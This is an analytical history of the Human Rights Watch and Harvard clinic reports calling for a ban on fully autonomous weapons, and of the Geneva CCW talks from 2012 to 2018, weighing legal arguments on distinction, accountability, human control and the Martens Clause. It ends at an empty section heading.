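# The Human Rights Watch and Harvard reports on killer robots and the Geneva weapons talks, 2012–2026

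## Losing Humanity and the first Geneva meeting, 2012–2014

Fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Between 2012 and 2020, Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that documents abuses and lobbies governments, published five main reports calling for a ban on these weapons. It produced most of them with the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School, where students do research under instructors. Bonnie Docherty, whom Harvard Law School names as lead author of the first report, worked at both organisations.

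The governments that Human Rights Watch and Harvard hoped to persuade meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol, agreed in 1995, bans blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch had a large part in it. Member states hold a short annual meeting, usually in November, to decide what to work on next. They do this by adopting a mandate, which lets a group discuss a subject, draft text or negotiate. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. A larger Review Conference, held about every five years, can set new directions. At the 2011 conference, states failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions.

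Campaigners cannot vote, but they may submit documents and, once registered, speak. Delegates read these documents. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2012), Belarus and Germany both complain that papers from campaign groups had misstated their positions, and Belarus adds that it might find it hard to join a consensus on admitting such groups. Decisions are made over a few days each year, so a report published the week before can reach diplomats while they are still settling what to say, but a report published the week after is too late until the next year's meeting.

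### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report released on 19 November 2012, sorts robotic weapons into three types by the human's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but a human watches it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and attacks without any human input.

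*Losing Humanity* counted as fully autonomous every out-of-the-loop weapon, and any on-the-loop weapon with so little human supervision that it was effectively out of the loop. For example, the operator of C-RAM, a gun system that shot down rockets over US bases in Iraq, had about half a second to overrule the computer, and in tests in August 2012 one person with a laptop commanded a swarm of drones. Including such weapons closes an obvious loophole but leaves the boundary vague, and the report acknowledged that drawing it would take further study.

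*Losing Humanity* said that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, but that some military and robotics experts expected one within 20 to 30 years. The estimates behind that figure varied widely. The UK Ministry of Defence had suggested in 2011 that autonomous swarms could be available by 2025, while many experts thought a weapon with human-level intelligence was impossible. Military plans were better evidence than these estimates. A US roadmap for ground robots gave full autonomy as the "ultimate goal", and South Korea was testing a border sentry gun that waited for a human command but reportedly also had an automatic mode.

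*Losing Humanity* called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both by treaty and in national law, and to review any technology that might lead to them from the start of its development. It also asked roboticists to adopt a code of conduct.

The legal case in *Losing Humanity* begins with distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians. Recent wars take place among civilians, and fighters often wear no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct, which requires judging their intentions. *Losing Humanity* argued that this takes emotions, which a machine lacks. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and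 two armed people.

Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose an autonomous aircraft correctly identifies an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus may turn into the street, so the likely number of civilian deaths keeps changing. Even with a perfect count, the aircraft would have to weigh those deaths against the value of killing this particular leader at this point in the war. Courts and armed forces judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done, and *Losing Humanity* argued that no one could program that judgment.

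Military necessity limits force to what defeating the enemy requires. To show how a robot might break this rule, *Losing Humanity* described a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The sentry cannot tell whether he is dying, lightly hurt, knocked down by the blast or faking an injury, so it might shoot him again unnecessarily.

The most developed answer to all this came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would review each attack the weapon had decided on before it could fire. The governor first runs yes-or-no checks on whether the law or the force's rules of engagement forbid the attack and whether orders require it. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the chance of military success and the likely harm to civilians as numbers, and an algorithm weighs them. The weapon may fire only if the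 attack breaks no constraint and minimizes civilian damage relative to the target's military importance. Arkin thought such a machine could behave better than soldiers because it would sense more, process information faster, and have no fear, anger or drive to protect itself.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC answered that the yes-or-no questions are harder than they look. Where nobody wears a uniform, deciding whether a person is a combatant requires reading that person's intentions, which the two groups thought machines could not do. The weighing stage requires numerical values for lives and targets, which nobody can provide. The groups also noted that Arkin himself considered it premature to say whether the governor would work. To those who hoped for machines with human-like reasoning, they replied that armies would probably field the weapons before anyone knew whether such reasoning was achievable.

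Parts of *Losing Humanity* have aged badly. It said that sensors could not pick out an armed insurgent, that moving traffic would overwhelm software, and that human-like AI was "still unattainable". These were judgements about the engineering of 2012, but the report often presented them as permanent facts. Its inference that a machine without emotions cannot understand people looks especially weak now that software can identify mood and intent from words and video with some success, whether or not it feels anything. This doesn't prove that a weapon could tell civilians from fighters under fire, but the argument can no longer rest on the claim that it is impossible.

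Better sensors would not answer the argument about compassion. *Losing Humanity* describes a soldier who could lawfully shoot a child pointing a gun, but thinks of his own children and looks for another way. It also describes troops who refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd. The objection in both cases is that a machine would obey. The report is clear that the law does not require this kind of mercy, so its absence cannot make a weapon illegal. The point about the reasonable commander also still holds in part, if it is read as a claim about who ought to make the judgement and not about who would make it most accurately. The report tends not to separate these two claims.

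Some of the sharpest criticism of this came from people who also wanted a ban. On the day of release, a commenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva complained of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and predicted that the campaign would get stuck in arguments about the limits of AI. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and philosophers, had already taken a different approach at its Berlin meeting in 2010. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, its members declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on violence, without claiming that any body of law or science proved them right.

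### The lawyers' reply

In February 2013, Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College responded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accusing Human Rights Watch of confusing a weapon that is unlawful in itself with the unlawful use of a lawful one. Biological weapons are unlawful whoever they are used against, whereas a rifle is lawful even though someone can murder a civilian with it. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1990–91 were too inaccurate to aim at a specific target inside a city, but a commander could lawfully use them against troops in open desert.

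He then applied this to robots, arguing that a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians at all would still be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert, or when launched from warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes, because no civilians would be there. For more crowded places, he described how humans could make the judgments beforehand. They would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold fire and a conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target. The weapon could raise the limit set for a single tank, for example, if it found a concentration of tanks.

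Schmitt dismissed the argument from compassion. Emotions restrain people, he wrote, but they have also driven massacres, from Rwanda to Darfur. He cited the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. *Losing Humanity* had cited the same disaster in a footnote as a reason for care with automatic defences. Schmitt pointed out that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, and that the crew had misread them.

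He also found that the report had omitted the duty to take feasible precautions in attack, which includes choosing the available weapon likely to harm civilians least. Under that rule, using a robot would already be illegal if a human-controlled weapon could do the job with less harm to civilians and no great risk to its operator, and a ban would lead to more civilian deaths in cases where the robot was the less harmful choice.

 

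Schmitt seems to be right on the narrow legal question, because one lawful use disproves the claim that the whole class of weapons could never comply with the law. But his safeguards depend on the people who set the thresholds, and a weapon that is lawful only in the desert could still be sent into a town. He also conceded that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future.

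Two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman, objected to a ban on other grounds. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* predicted that autonomy would arrive in small steps, none of them an obvious point at which to impose a ban. For example, a scout robot might first alert a soldier, a later version might fire unless the soldier vetoed it, and a still later one might ask permission only when it expected civilian harm. Anderson and Waxman saw no basis for saying that machines would never meet the legal tests, and they thought early systems could avoid the hardest judgements by following blunt rules, such as never firing with any human inside a set radius. They found the moral objection to machines killing hard to answer, since one either accepts the principle or does not, but they expected driverless cars and robot surgery to weaken it gradually. Schmitt had called a ban premature,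 but Anderson and Waxman also opposed waiting and wanted governments to start at once on shared standards and weapons reviews.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum written for CCW delegates that November. It was more careful than the 2012 report, calling it "questionable" whether the weapons could meet the law, where the earlier report had said they "would be incapable" of doing so. *The Need for New Law* argued that existing law deals mainly with use, whereas a treaty could also stop development and production, and could help close the gap in accountability for unlawful killings. It appealed to public conscience and to the precautionary principle, under which states may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. In response to the charge that a ban was premature, it cited the blinding-laser protocol,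 which states agreed before anyone had deployed the weapon widely. These arguments do not refute the desert example, but they move the dispute from whether a particular use is lawful to whether the weapon should exist, which was probably the right question from the start.

### A release that missed the meeting

*Losing Humanity* came out on 19 November 2012, three days after the CCW's annual meeting closed, so it was not one of the reports timed to a Geneva session. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the meeting's dates as 15 to 16 November. Autonomous weapons were not yet on the CCW's programme of work. Steve Goose, the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, addressed the meeting on 15 November, but according to the UN record he spoke about white phosphorus and other incendiary weapons. Human Rights Watch's press release, issued from Washington, did not mention the CCW, and the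 report's recommendations called for a treaty without specifying where states should negotiate it.

On 21 November, two days after the release, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive allowed human-supervised systems to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack, but not to select people as targets. It also allowed autonomous systems to use non-lethal force, such as electronic jamming. Anything beyond that needed senior approval before development and again before fielding. Such a policy takes more than two days to write, so the published report cannot have caused it.

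The directive also defined autonomous weapons more broadly than Human Rights Watch did. It counted supervised systems as autonomous, a category that includes the Patriot missile defence US forces had run for years, while Human Rights Watch had excluded existing missile defences as merely "automatic". Carpenter (2012), in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thought the Pentagon had probably strengthened the ban movement by making the weapons official, and had also shifted the debate by contemplating more autonomy than campaigners had feared.

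### How the subject reached the CCW

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. By November the campaign had 44 member organisations in 22 countries, according to Wareham (2013), who spoke for it in Geneva.

On 30 May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He asked states for national moratoria on producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons, and for an expert panel to study them. In response, two dozen countries spoke about the subject at the UN for the first time. Anderson, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objected that a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested in such weapons and would raise the same problems of definition as a ban.

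Heyns's intervention only partly echoed *Losing Humanity*, because the rapporteur's office had raised the issue first. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had warned in 2010 that human rights groups had almost entirely neglected it, and *Losing Humanity* quoted that warning on its first page, before there was any campaign.

France chaired the CCW's 2013 annual meeting, and its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a mandate to discuss the weapons in 2014. Campaigners took the November memorandum to delegates before the decision, and Human Rights Watch publicised a list of 34 governments that had spoken on the subject since May. On 15 November the member states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following May. Goose called the decision a major leap forward in a statement from Human Rights Watch (2013). The memorandum had asked for talks "with an eye to negotiating a new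 protocol", but the states agreed only to hold discussions.

The report certainly shaped the argument. Schmitt wrote to rebut it. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), an Opinio Juris post introducing Anderson and Waxman's essay, explains that their earlier piece had not dealt chiefly with a ban because the campaign did not yet exist. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, had found in earlier research that the prominence of a campaign against a weapon depends largely on whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross take up the issue. On the day the report was released, she predicted that the subject would move to the centre of disarmament work. The British group Article 36 had called for a ban seven months earlier but received far less notice.

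*Losing Humanity* is less closely linked to the mandate. Human Rights Watch counted government statements from the day Heyns presented his report, and thanked the French chair for his leadership. At the same 2013 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) also pressed for a mandate on incendiary weapons, as it had for several years, and in November 2014 Goose (2014), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*, was still asking for negotiations on them. The same organisation was lobbying the same diplomats, but without success on incendiary weapons. It probably helped that autonomous weapons were new, that no army had to give anything up, and that a willing chair was offering only a discussion. From the record, I think *Losing Humanity* made a campaign possible, and Heyns and France turned the campaign's subject into an agenda item.

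### The expert meeting of May 2014

The two publishers prepared new material for the meeting. Human Rights Watch (2014) issued a paper dated 8 May that responded to the main arguments against a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* followed on 12 May, in the week of the talks, and turned from war to policing.

Outside armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law allow officers to kill only to protect life, as a last resort, and with force proportionate to the threat. *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) expressed doubt that a robot could talk an armed man into surrendering, and noted that a person facing a machine might not know how to behave and could accidentally look threatening. It also argued that victims' families would struggle to obtain a remedy, since courts could not punish the machine and would rarely be able to convict its makers or commanders.

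Much of this repeats the 2012 claims about what machines cannot read in a person's face or voice, and a later Human Rights Watch text still relies on "subtle cues of human behavior". The newer argument, from dignity, was that letting a machine decide to kill someone denies that person's worth, because an inanimate machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means. This objection applies however accurate the machine becomes.

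Simon-Michel chaired the talks, which closed on 16 May. In the campaign's closing statement, Wareham (2014) told delegates that the depth and breadth of their contributions showed they were right to take up the subject.

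## Mind the Gap, Making the Case and the start of formal talks, 2015–2016

In November 2014 the CCW's member states agreed to hold a second informal meeting on autonomous weapons, from 13 to 17 April 2015. Human Rights Watch and IHRC released their next report, *Mind the Gap*, on 8 April, this time clearly planning the release around the meeting. *Mind the Gap* examined who is accountable when a machine kills someone unlawfully, a problem that *Shaking the Foundations* had only touched on. Human Rights Watch (2015) announced from Geneva that it would distribute the report at the meeting, and on the opening day it reminded delegates that it had just presented the report at a side event.

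### Who could be guilty

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written by Docherty with Harvard students, examines who could be held legally responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Suppose an army sends one into a town to attack enemy fighters, and it shoots a family in a doorway. A soldier who did this on purpose would be committing a war crime. But a crime requires a state of mind, usually intent, as well as an act. Docherty argues that when the machine performs the act, in most cases nobody has the intent.

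No court could convict the weapon itself, because a machine has no intentions and cannot suffer or learn from punishment, and international tribunals try only human beings.

The operator sent the weapon out but did not choose the family as a target. Docherty wrote that under international criminal law, operators are directly responsible for such deaths only if they deployed the weapon intending a crime. Some lawyers see the weapon as a tool and others compare it to a soldier under orders, but she thought the distinction made no difference, because either way the operator probably did not foresee the attack. Even if an operator meant to kill civilians, proving it could be hard. The operator and the programmers have both, in effect, given the weapon orders, and each can blame the other.

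Programmers and manufacturers face the same test. They would be guilty if they designed the weapon to kill civilians, but not if they failed to foresee that it would. They also know less than the operator about the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

Commanders are a harder case because the law already punishes them for some crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty if they had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Docherty's first objection was that the doctrine requires the subordinate to have committed a complete crime, which a machine without a state of mind cannot do.

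Even if a court overlooked that, it would have to decide whether the commander knew or had reason to know of the attack. A commander would know beforehand only if the weapon reported its target before firing, and if a human could then review and veto each strike, the weapon would not be fully autonomous. "Reason to know" requires information alarming enough to justify an inquiry, such as earlier crimes by the same troops. With software, it is unclear whether one weapon mistaking a civilian for a fighter would put the commander on notice about every weapon of that model, or about other kinds of error, such as misjudging proportionality.

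A commander who knew about the danger might still be unable to stop it. The weapon could fire too quickly for anyone to intervene, or keep operating after losing contact with its base, an ability its supporters count as an advantage. Punishing the weapon afterwards would be pointless. The commander might therefore lack effective control, which the tribunals define as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

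Docherty argued that an autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully several times before a commander had any warning, and so before any human had a duty to stop it. No one would be guilty of those deaths, whereas a soldier who commits an unexpected murder is guilty even if the commander is innocent.

### Suing for damages

Civil law requires less, since the family's relatives could claim that someone had been negligent or reckless. Docherty examined whether such a claim could succeed under US law. American courts are unusually favorable to people who sue, and American companies lead in the technology, so she reasoned that a claim that failed there would probably fail elsewhere.

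The US government is immune from civil suits unless it waives its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it, with exceptions for policy decisions, combat activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. Choosing to use an autonomous weapon would probably count as a policy decision, and the other two exceptions would cover most wars. The heirs of passengers on the airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes sued the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon, and lost because of the combat exception. Contractors have another defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide a known danger.

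Even without these immunities, the relatives would still have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect means the product departed from its design. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer such a defect, because brakes that work as designed do not normally fail. A civilian's death is much weaker evidence of a defect, because the laws of war allow some civilian deaths and a weapon may cause them while working as intended.

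A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts ask what level of safety an ordinary consumer expects, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh the product's risks against its benefits. The manufacturer could then argue that the weapon protects soldiers' lives, while the relatives would have few similar weapons to compare it with. They would also need to pay for lawyers and software experts, probably in a distant country, and the government might declare the technology a state secret.

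A no-fault scheme would avoid most of these difficulties, because victims would only have to prove that the weapon had harmed them. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines this way, and legal scholars have proposed the same for self-driving cars. Docherty doubted that many governments would agree to it. She also pointed out that such schemes usually support products that society wants despite their dangers, and nobody had shown that these weapons were among them. Her main objection was that compensation does not assign blame, so it does little to deter further killings and does not recognise that someone has wronged the victims.

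### How large the gap is

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), the next main report, quotes several lawyers who rejected the argument. Anderson and Waxman thought it a mistake to give up weapons that might reduce harm on the battlefield just to ensure that a human could always be held accountable. Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher denied that responsibility disappears when no human controls a particular attack, arguing that people still make the legal judgments, only earlier.

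*Mind the Gap* discusses recklessness only under civil law, which is a serious omission because many countries punish reckless killing as a crime. A commander who knows that an autonomous weapon often mistakes civilians for fighters in a crowd, and sends it into a market anyway, could be guilty of that crime without wanting any civilians to die. Docherty's case depends on these weapons being unpredictable, and the less predictable a weapon is, the more reckless it is to release it among civilians.

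The remaining case is an army that tests its weapon thoroughly, deploys it carefully and still causes deaths that no one could have foreseen. Docherty is probably right that nobody would be criminally liable, but the same would be true if an ordinary guided missile malfunctioned and hit a house. She replied in the press release that calling such killings an "accident" or a "glitch" would trivialise them. She has a point, because the weapon would have selected its victims, which a faulty missile does not do. But this moral distinction doesn't show that criminal law has failed.

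Much of the gap in civil liability has little to do with autonomy. The Vincennes had a human crew, and its victims' families still could not sue. People injured in ordinary air strikes face the same immunities, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove them.

States also remain responsible for their forces, and Docherty conceded that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible. She set this aside because the report was about punishing individuals and companies. State responsibility deserved more attention, since pressure on a state can change how its army behaves. Victims would still find it difficult to hold a state responsible themselves, because the International Court of Justice, in a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, upheld states' immunity from civil suits even over serious violations of international law. A family might have to rely on its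 own government to take up the case.

In *Making the Case*, the two groups proposed that a treaty banning the weapons could require states to hold violators responsible. That would close much of the accountability gap, but a treaty could also require states to punish reckless deployment without banning the weapons. The gap is therefore a good argument for new law but a weaker one for a ban.

### Accountability at the April 2015 meeting

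Representatives of 90 countries attended the talks, which Michael Biontino of Germany chaired. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) records what they said about accountability. Norway warned that a gap in accountability would have serious consequences, since robots have no moral judgment. Belarus said there was no legal framework for deciding whom to blame, and gave the example of a pensioner who puts her cat in the microwave. Cuba asked how the International Criminal Court could establish responsibility. France wanted to examine the chain of accountability, because the laws of war need criminal law to support them.

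Poland devoted a statement to the military view of accountability, and Sweden said that accountability must always remain with humans. Zambia, speaking on the subject for the first time, said it would not support weapons that weakened responsibility. The UK described its own system of command responsibility and saw no reason why existing law could not cope with more automation. Israel said that the people who develop and use such a weapon are responsible for making sure it operates lawfully.

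Hardly anyone wanted to free humans from responsibility, and the GGE later adopted the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. But Norway saw the need for human accountability as a reason to worry about the weapons, while Israel and the UK thought the existing rules already ensured it. The report may have given delegates a fuller version of the argument, but they did not need it to learn of the problem. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had written in 2007 about the difficulty of punishing robots, and Human Rights Watch had been raising accountability with CCW delegates since 2013.

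Human Rights Watch wanted states to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that November. The group would meet for three or four weeks over the following year, and the 2016 Review Conference would then authorise negotiations on a new protocol. At least a dozen states supported a GGE, including Austria, Germany and Pakistan. The UK preferred another informal meeting, France wanted to renew the existing mandate, and India was cautious. States agreed to hold a third informal meeting in April 2016.

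### Meaningful human control

For that meeting, Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates. They argued that a human must control the selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack, not just the operation as a whole. A commander who chose the targets could be directly liable for an unlawful attack. If the law required such control, using a weapon without it could itself be a crime, even if no one was killed unlawfully.

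The memorandum found precedents in older treaties. A 1907 convention prohibited unanchored sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits landmines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. These comparisons are useful because they concern what humans do with a weapon and don't depend on predicting the limits of AI.

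By the groups' count, at least nine states referred to human control at the 2014 expert meeting and at least 27 did so in 2015, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. France found the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague. The United States and Israel preferred to speak of human judgment, and Israel thought that designing, testing and deploying a weapon already involved enough of it. Human Rights Watch had told the 2015 meeting that anyone who required meaningful human control was in effect supporting a ban, so a government that liked the phrase but did not want a ban had good reason to leave it undefined.

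More than 90 countries attended the third informal meeting on 11–15 April 2016. In her *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty repeated the accountability argument and connected it to human control. She said that if the machine decides whom to attack, there is no human to hold responsible for the decision. The meeting recommended that the Review Conference in December consider setting up a GGE.

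### *Making the Case*

Human Rights Watch and IHRC released *Making the Case* on 9 December 2016, three days before the conference opened. Human Rights Watch (2016) used the announcement to call for a GGE that would work towards a ban. The 49-page report expands the 2014 paper on the main arguments against a ban. It answers 16 objections, each with a short rebuttal followed by a longer analysis. The format suits a delegate who needs a quick answer, and it let the authors quote their opponents directly. But it gives some difficult objections no more room than easy ones.

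One objection to a new treaty was that existing law is enough, since it already prohibits unlawful uses of autonomous weapons. The groups repeated their 2013 answer that a treaty could cover development and production as well as use. They also expected a treaty to stigmatise the weapons, even among states that did not join. States had already added treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions to the general rules.

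Critics also pointed to the legal reviews that states are supposed to carry out before adopting a new weapon. The groups answered that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that no state was known to have abandoned a weapon because it failed a review. This is good evidence against relying on reviews, but it does not show that a ban would work better, because states that skip their reviews might also refuse to join a treaty.

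Another objection, which Arkin had also raised, was that machines without fear or anger could be more humane than soldiers. *Making the Case* concedes that this has some merit, but argues that people also have a strong resistance to killing. It quotes a retired US Army Ranger who had studied the subject and believed that many soldiers would die before overcoming this resistance. It also returns to the point in *Losing Humanity* about troops who refuse to fire on a crowd.

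The appeal to a resistance to killing is the weaker of the two replies. The research the report cites is largely about reluctance to kill enemy soldiers, and the report assumes that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians. Schmitt had already named massacres in which emotion had the opposite effect. Settling the matter would require comparing the killings that compassion prevents with those that fear and anger cause, which the report does not attempt. The point about disobedient troops is stronger because it does not depend on how soldiers behave on average.

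The report responds better to Schmitt's example of a desert with no civilians, where even a crude autonomous weapon would be lawful. It points out that defenders of cluster munitions had also said armies could lawfully use them against an isolated target in an empty desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history does not refute Schmitt's legal point, but it is a practical reason not to base policy on it.

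The objection most relevant to the talks was that states could not negotiate before they had defined the weapons. Making the Case replied that most governments already agreed that the weapons' essential feature was a lack of human control, and that negotiators on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had all settled the exact definition near the end. The precedents are accurate, but deciding how much human supervision is enough may be harder than defining a landmine.

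### The blinding-laser precedent

*Making the Case* used the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, as the 2013 memorandum had, to show that a preemptive ban was possible. The two groups had already written a separate paper on this precedent in November 2015. The states that adopted the protocol had not agreed that blinding lasers broke the existing rules, but many were horrified by the idea of deliberately blinding people. Campaigners and experts also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies.

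The protocol proves that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance. But it covers the transfer and use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, while the campaign also wanted to prohibit the development and production of autonomous weapons. Autonomy can also be part of almost any weapon, whereas blinding lasers have one easily recognised effect. A dataset that the researcher Heather Roff published in 2016 identified 284 weapons systems with autonomous features, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*. Human Rights Watch's announcement named six countries that were developing weapons with increasing autonomy, including the United States, Russia and China. Human Rights Watch and Harvard acknowledged differences between the two cases but thought that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons strengthened the argument for a ban, though it also means that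 powerful armies would give up more by accepting one.

China nevertheless cited the blinding-laser protocol in a position paper for the Review Conference. It questioned whether existing law was adequate and became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to support a binding instrument.

### The Fifth Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016 under Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, and Docherty was due to present *Making the Case* at a lunchtime briefing on 14 December. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that states adopted their decisions on the last day. The decision on autonomous weapons, restated in the CCW's *Final report* (2017), created an "open-ended" GGE, meaning any interested state could take part. The group would meet for ten days in 2017, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.

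The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) said that governments had "heeded the call of civil society". The campaign had been asking for a GGE since at least April 2015. *Making the Case* deserves much less of the credit, because the April 2016 meeting had recommended the group eight months before the report appeared. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, described widespread support for the recommendation at the preparatory meeting that ended on 2 September. On the eve of the conference, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Making the Case for Action* listed the report among several new publications and noted that the proposal for a GGE was already before the states.

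The main obstacle was Russia, the only country that had explicitly opposed the group. It said a GGE was premature without an agreed definition of the weapons, and under the consensus rule its objection alone could have stopped the decision. Russia gave way at the conference, but the campaign's account gives no reason. The report's answer on definitions addressed Russia's objection, so it may have helped in the last few days. There is no evidence that it changed Russia's mind, and Wareham had already gone to Moscow to argue the campaign's case at the end of September, more than two months earlier.

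Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) pointed out that earlier GGEs had led to binding protocols. Reaching Critical Will's *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* complained that states had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them. France, the UK and the United States had supported the new group but wanted it to concentrate on sharing best practices and making weapons reviews more transparent. *Making the Case* had asked for a group whose ultimate aim was a ban, but the states did not give the new group that aim.

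## Heed the Call and the appeal to public conscience, 2018–2019

The GGE still had no goal beyond discussion when it met for a week in April 2018 and another in late August. Human Rights Watch published *Heed the Call* (2018), a 46-page report produced with IHRC, on 21 August, six days before the second week began. Docherty was again the lead writer, and Human Rights Watch (2018) announced that she would present it at a briefing for delegates on 28 August. The two groups asked CCW states to adopt a mandate that November to negotiate a ban, and to finish the negotiations by the end of 2019.

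*Heed the Call* based its argument on one sentence in the laws of war, the Martens Clause. *Losing Humanity* had discussed the Clause only briefly in 2012, saying that many people found the weapons shocking and that states should take this into account. Docherty now tried to turn it into a test that a weapon could pass or fail.

### A sentence from 1899

The modern wording of the Martens Clause comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty are still protected by international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

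Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the original version of the Martens Clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock. The great powers wanted a treaty that spelled out the rights and duties of occupying armies, while smaller countries thought the draft rules did too little to protect civilians. The Clause let people who resisted an occupation claim some protection even in cases the treaty did not cover. *Heed the Call* notes in a footnote that a minority of scholars doubt this story. One of them, Rotem Giladi, thinks Martens was serving the interests of an expanding Russian empire.

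In 1949 the drafters of the Geneva Conventions put the Martens Clause in the articles on withdrawal, so that a state leaving the treaties would not escape the law altogether. Protocol I moved it to the general principles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of these treaties, explained that no code can be complete and that the Clause should continue to apply as technology changes. The Clause also appears in the preamble of the CCW.

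The International Court of Justice discussed the Martens Clause in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges wrote that its "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and that it had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But they did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to outlaw a weapon with the Clause alone.

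### What the Clause can do to a weapon

Since the Martens Clause covers only what treaties leave out, critics can deny that it applies. Schmitt and Thurnher thought existing law was adequate for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answered that rules such as distinction and proportionality apply only in general terms, and that no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. They were right, but the same is true of most new weapons when they first appear.

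Lawyers also disagree about what the Clause does once it applies. Britain took the narrowest view before the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case. It said the Clause serves only as a reminder that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. On this view, anyone who thinks a weapon is illegal must still point to a rule of customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are legally bound to do it. Docherty objected that this reading gives the words about humanity and conscience no effect, whereas lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has a purpose.

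Others treat the two phrases as legal standards in their own right, so that a weapon that violates either one is unlawful. The ICRC wrote this in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, though in 2018 it acknowledged a debate over whether the Clause was a binding standard or an ethical guideline. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a position in between. He thought lawyers should read a doubtful rule of international law in the way that best fits humanity and public conscience.

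Docherty did not choose among these views. She claimed only that the Clause at a minimum gives states factors to consider. This is prudent, but it does not support the report's statement elsewhere that the weapons "would contravene" the Clause, because a state could meet that minimum by considering public conscience carefully and then build the weapons anyway. The recommendation to write a treaty is still reasonable whichever view is right, because widespread moral doubt about a weapon and uncertainty about the law are together a decent reason for one.

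Governments also disagreed about the Martens Clause. In 2015 the United States told the CCW that the Clause was "not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that humanity and conscience were relevant to the ethics of automation in war. In the same week of talks, Russia called the Clause an integral part of customary international law, but it later opposed a treaty.

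### Can a machine be humane?

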